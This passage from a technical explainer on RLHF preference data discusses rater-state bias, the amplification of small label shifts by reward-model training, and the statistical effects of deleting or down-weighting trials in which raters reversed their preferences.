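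The method assumes that all raters have the same boundary, meaning that they are equally cautious. It would therefore give less weight to a careful rater who reads slowly than to a hasty one with the same preference. It could also underestimate preferences after a late reversal. A rater who finds the hot-water warning on a second reading may end up with a strong preference, but the extra reading time would make it look weak. Before applying the method to long answers, researchers would need to separate reading time from deciding time.

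### Labels that shift with the rater's state

More labels reduce random errors, but they don't remove errors that are all in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for one possible source of such errors, a shift in raters' preferences after long exposure to stressful or distressing work.

If a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of choosing A over B by $\delta$, the average chance rises by $f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that should split 50:50 splits 53:47, and A's reward rises by 0.12 points relative to B's. Training against the reward model can amplify this small gap. If the penalty for moving away from the starting model has strength 0.1, the odds of producing A instead of B rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or about 3.3.

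Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. For illustration, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among raters doing this work. High inter-rater agreement would not rule out a shift, because raters who shift together still agree.

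The researchers predict that strained raters will favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They audit AI outputs for this style using 50 prompts in each of four categories: trauma, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline safety cases. They collect at least five responses per prompt and measure features such as how early validation appears and its ratio to practical advice. If the hypothesis is right, the style should be strongest on the distressing prompts.

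This is still a proposal, and the planned pilot would only check whether the measurements work. Even a clear result couldn't show that the raters' state was responsible, since developers may train models to sound comforting on purpose. A more direct test would have raters compare the same pairs before and after working through distressing material. Random instability should produce about as many switches from output A to output B as from B to A, while a change of state should produce more switches in one direction.

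### Discarding reversed trials or giving them less weight

Deleting every trial with a late reversal, the simplest use of a reversal log, removes close pairs far more often than clear ones. In the two-look model with a reliability of 0.8, the chance of a late reversal falls sharply as the true preference gap, measured in standard deviations of output quality, grows.

| True preference gap | Chance of a late reversal |
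|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 0.5% |

Deletion also makes the remaining labels look too certain. If a rater has an 80% chance of favouring A on each of two independent looks, they will favour A both times in 64% of trials and B both times in 4%. Among the trials the developer keeps, A wins 94% of the time, and the score difference rises from 1.39 to 2.77. The difference doubles whatever the rater's original preference.

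Deleting reversals also removes a larger share of careful raters' labels. Suppose two raters have the same first impressions, which are right 85% of the time. One submits them unchanged, while the other rereads everything and corrects every mistake. Deleting reversals removes 15% of the second rater's labels, all of them correct, and keeps all of the first rater's errors. Filtering out inconsistent raters similarly risks changing whose judgements remain.

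Studies of discarding close or doubtful pairs give conflicting results. The two below rank pairs by AI scores or confidence, not by whether people reversed their preferences. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small model labelled pairs for a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels the small model was most confident about raised the larger model's average accuracy from 66.7% to 70.0%. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), discarding the 90% of pairs with the smallest score gaps sharply reduced performance, though the loss of so much data could explain this.

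*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) controlled for quantity by training on sets of 5,000 pairs. Close pairs gave worse results than clear ones, but the paper argues for keeping them and training on the clear pairs first. Close pairs can therefore be useful alongside others even if they are poor training data on their own.

Weighting is a safer default than deletion because it keeps some information from close pairs and corrected mistakes. Developers can still delete pairs by giving them zero weight if the data support it. But a badly chosen weight would have the same faults as deletion in a milder form.

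No published study appears to have trained a reward model on logged early or late reversals. Broukhim and colleagues recorded late reversals but didn't train a reward model on them. Researchers who predict preferences from cursor and gaze records don't know which output the rater favoured at each moment.

A fair test would train the same reward model four times: on all trials, with the reversed trials removed, with the same number of random trials removed, and with the reversed trials given less weight. The random deletions would separate the effect of removing reversals from the effect of having less data. The test set would need to have fresh labels from several raters and include pairs on which people had reversed. Otherwise, removing those pairs from training could look like an improvement only because the test had left them out too.
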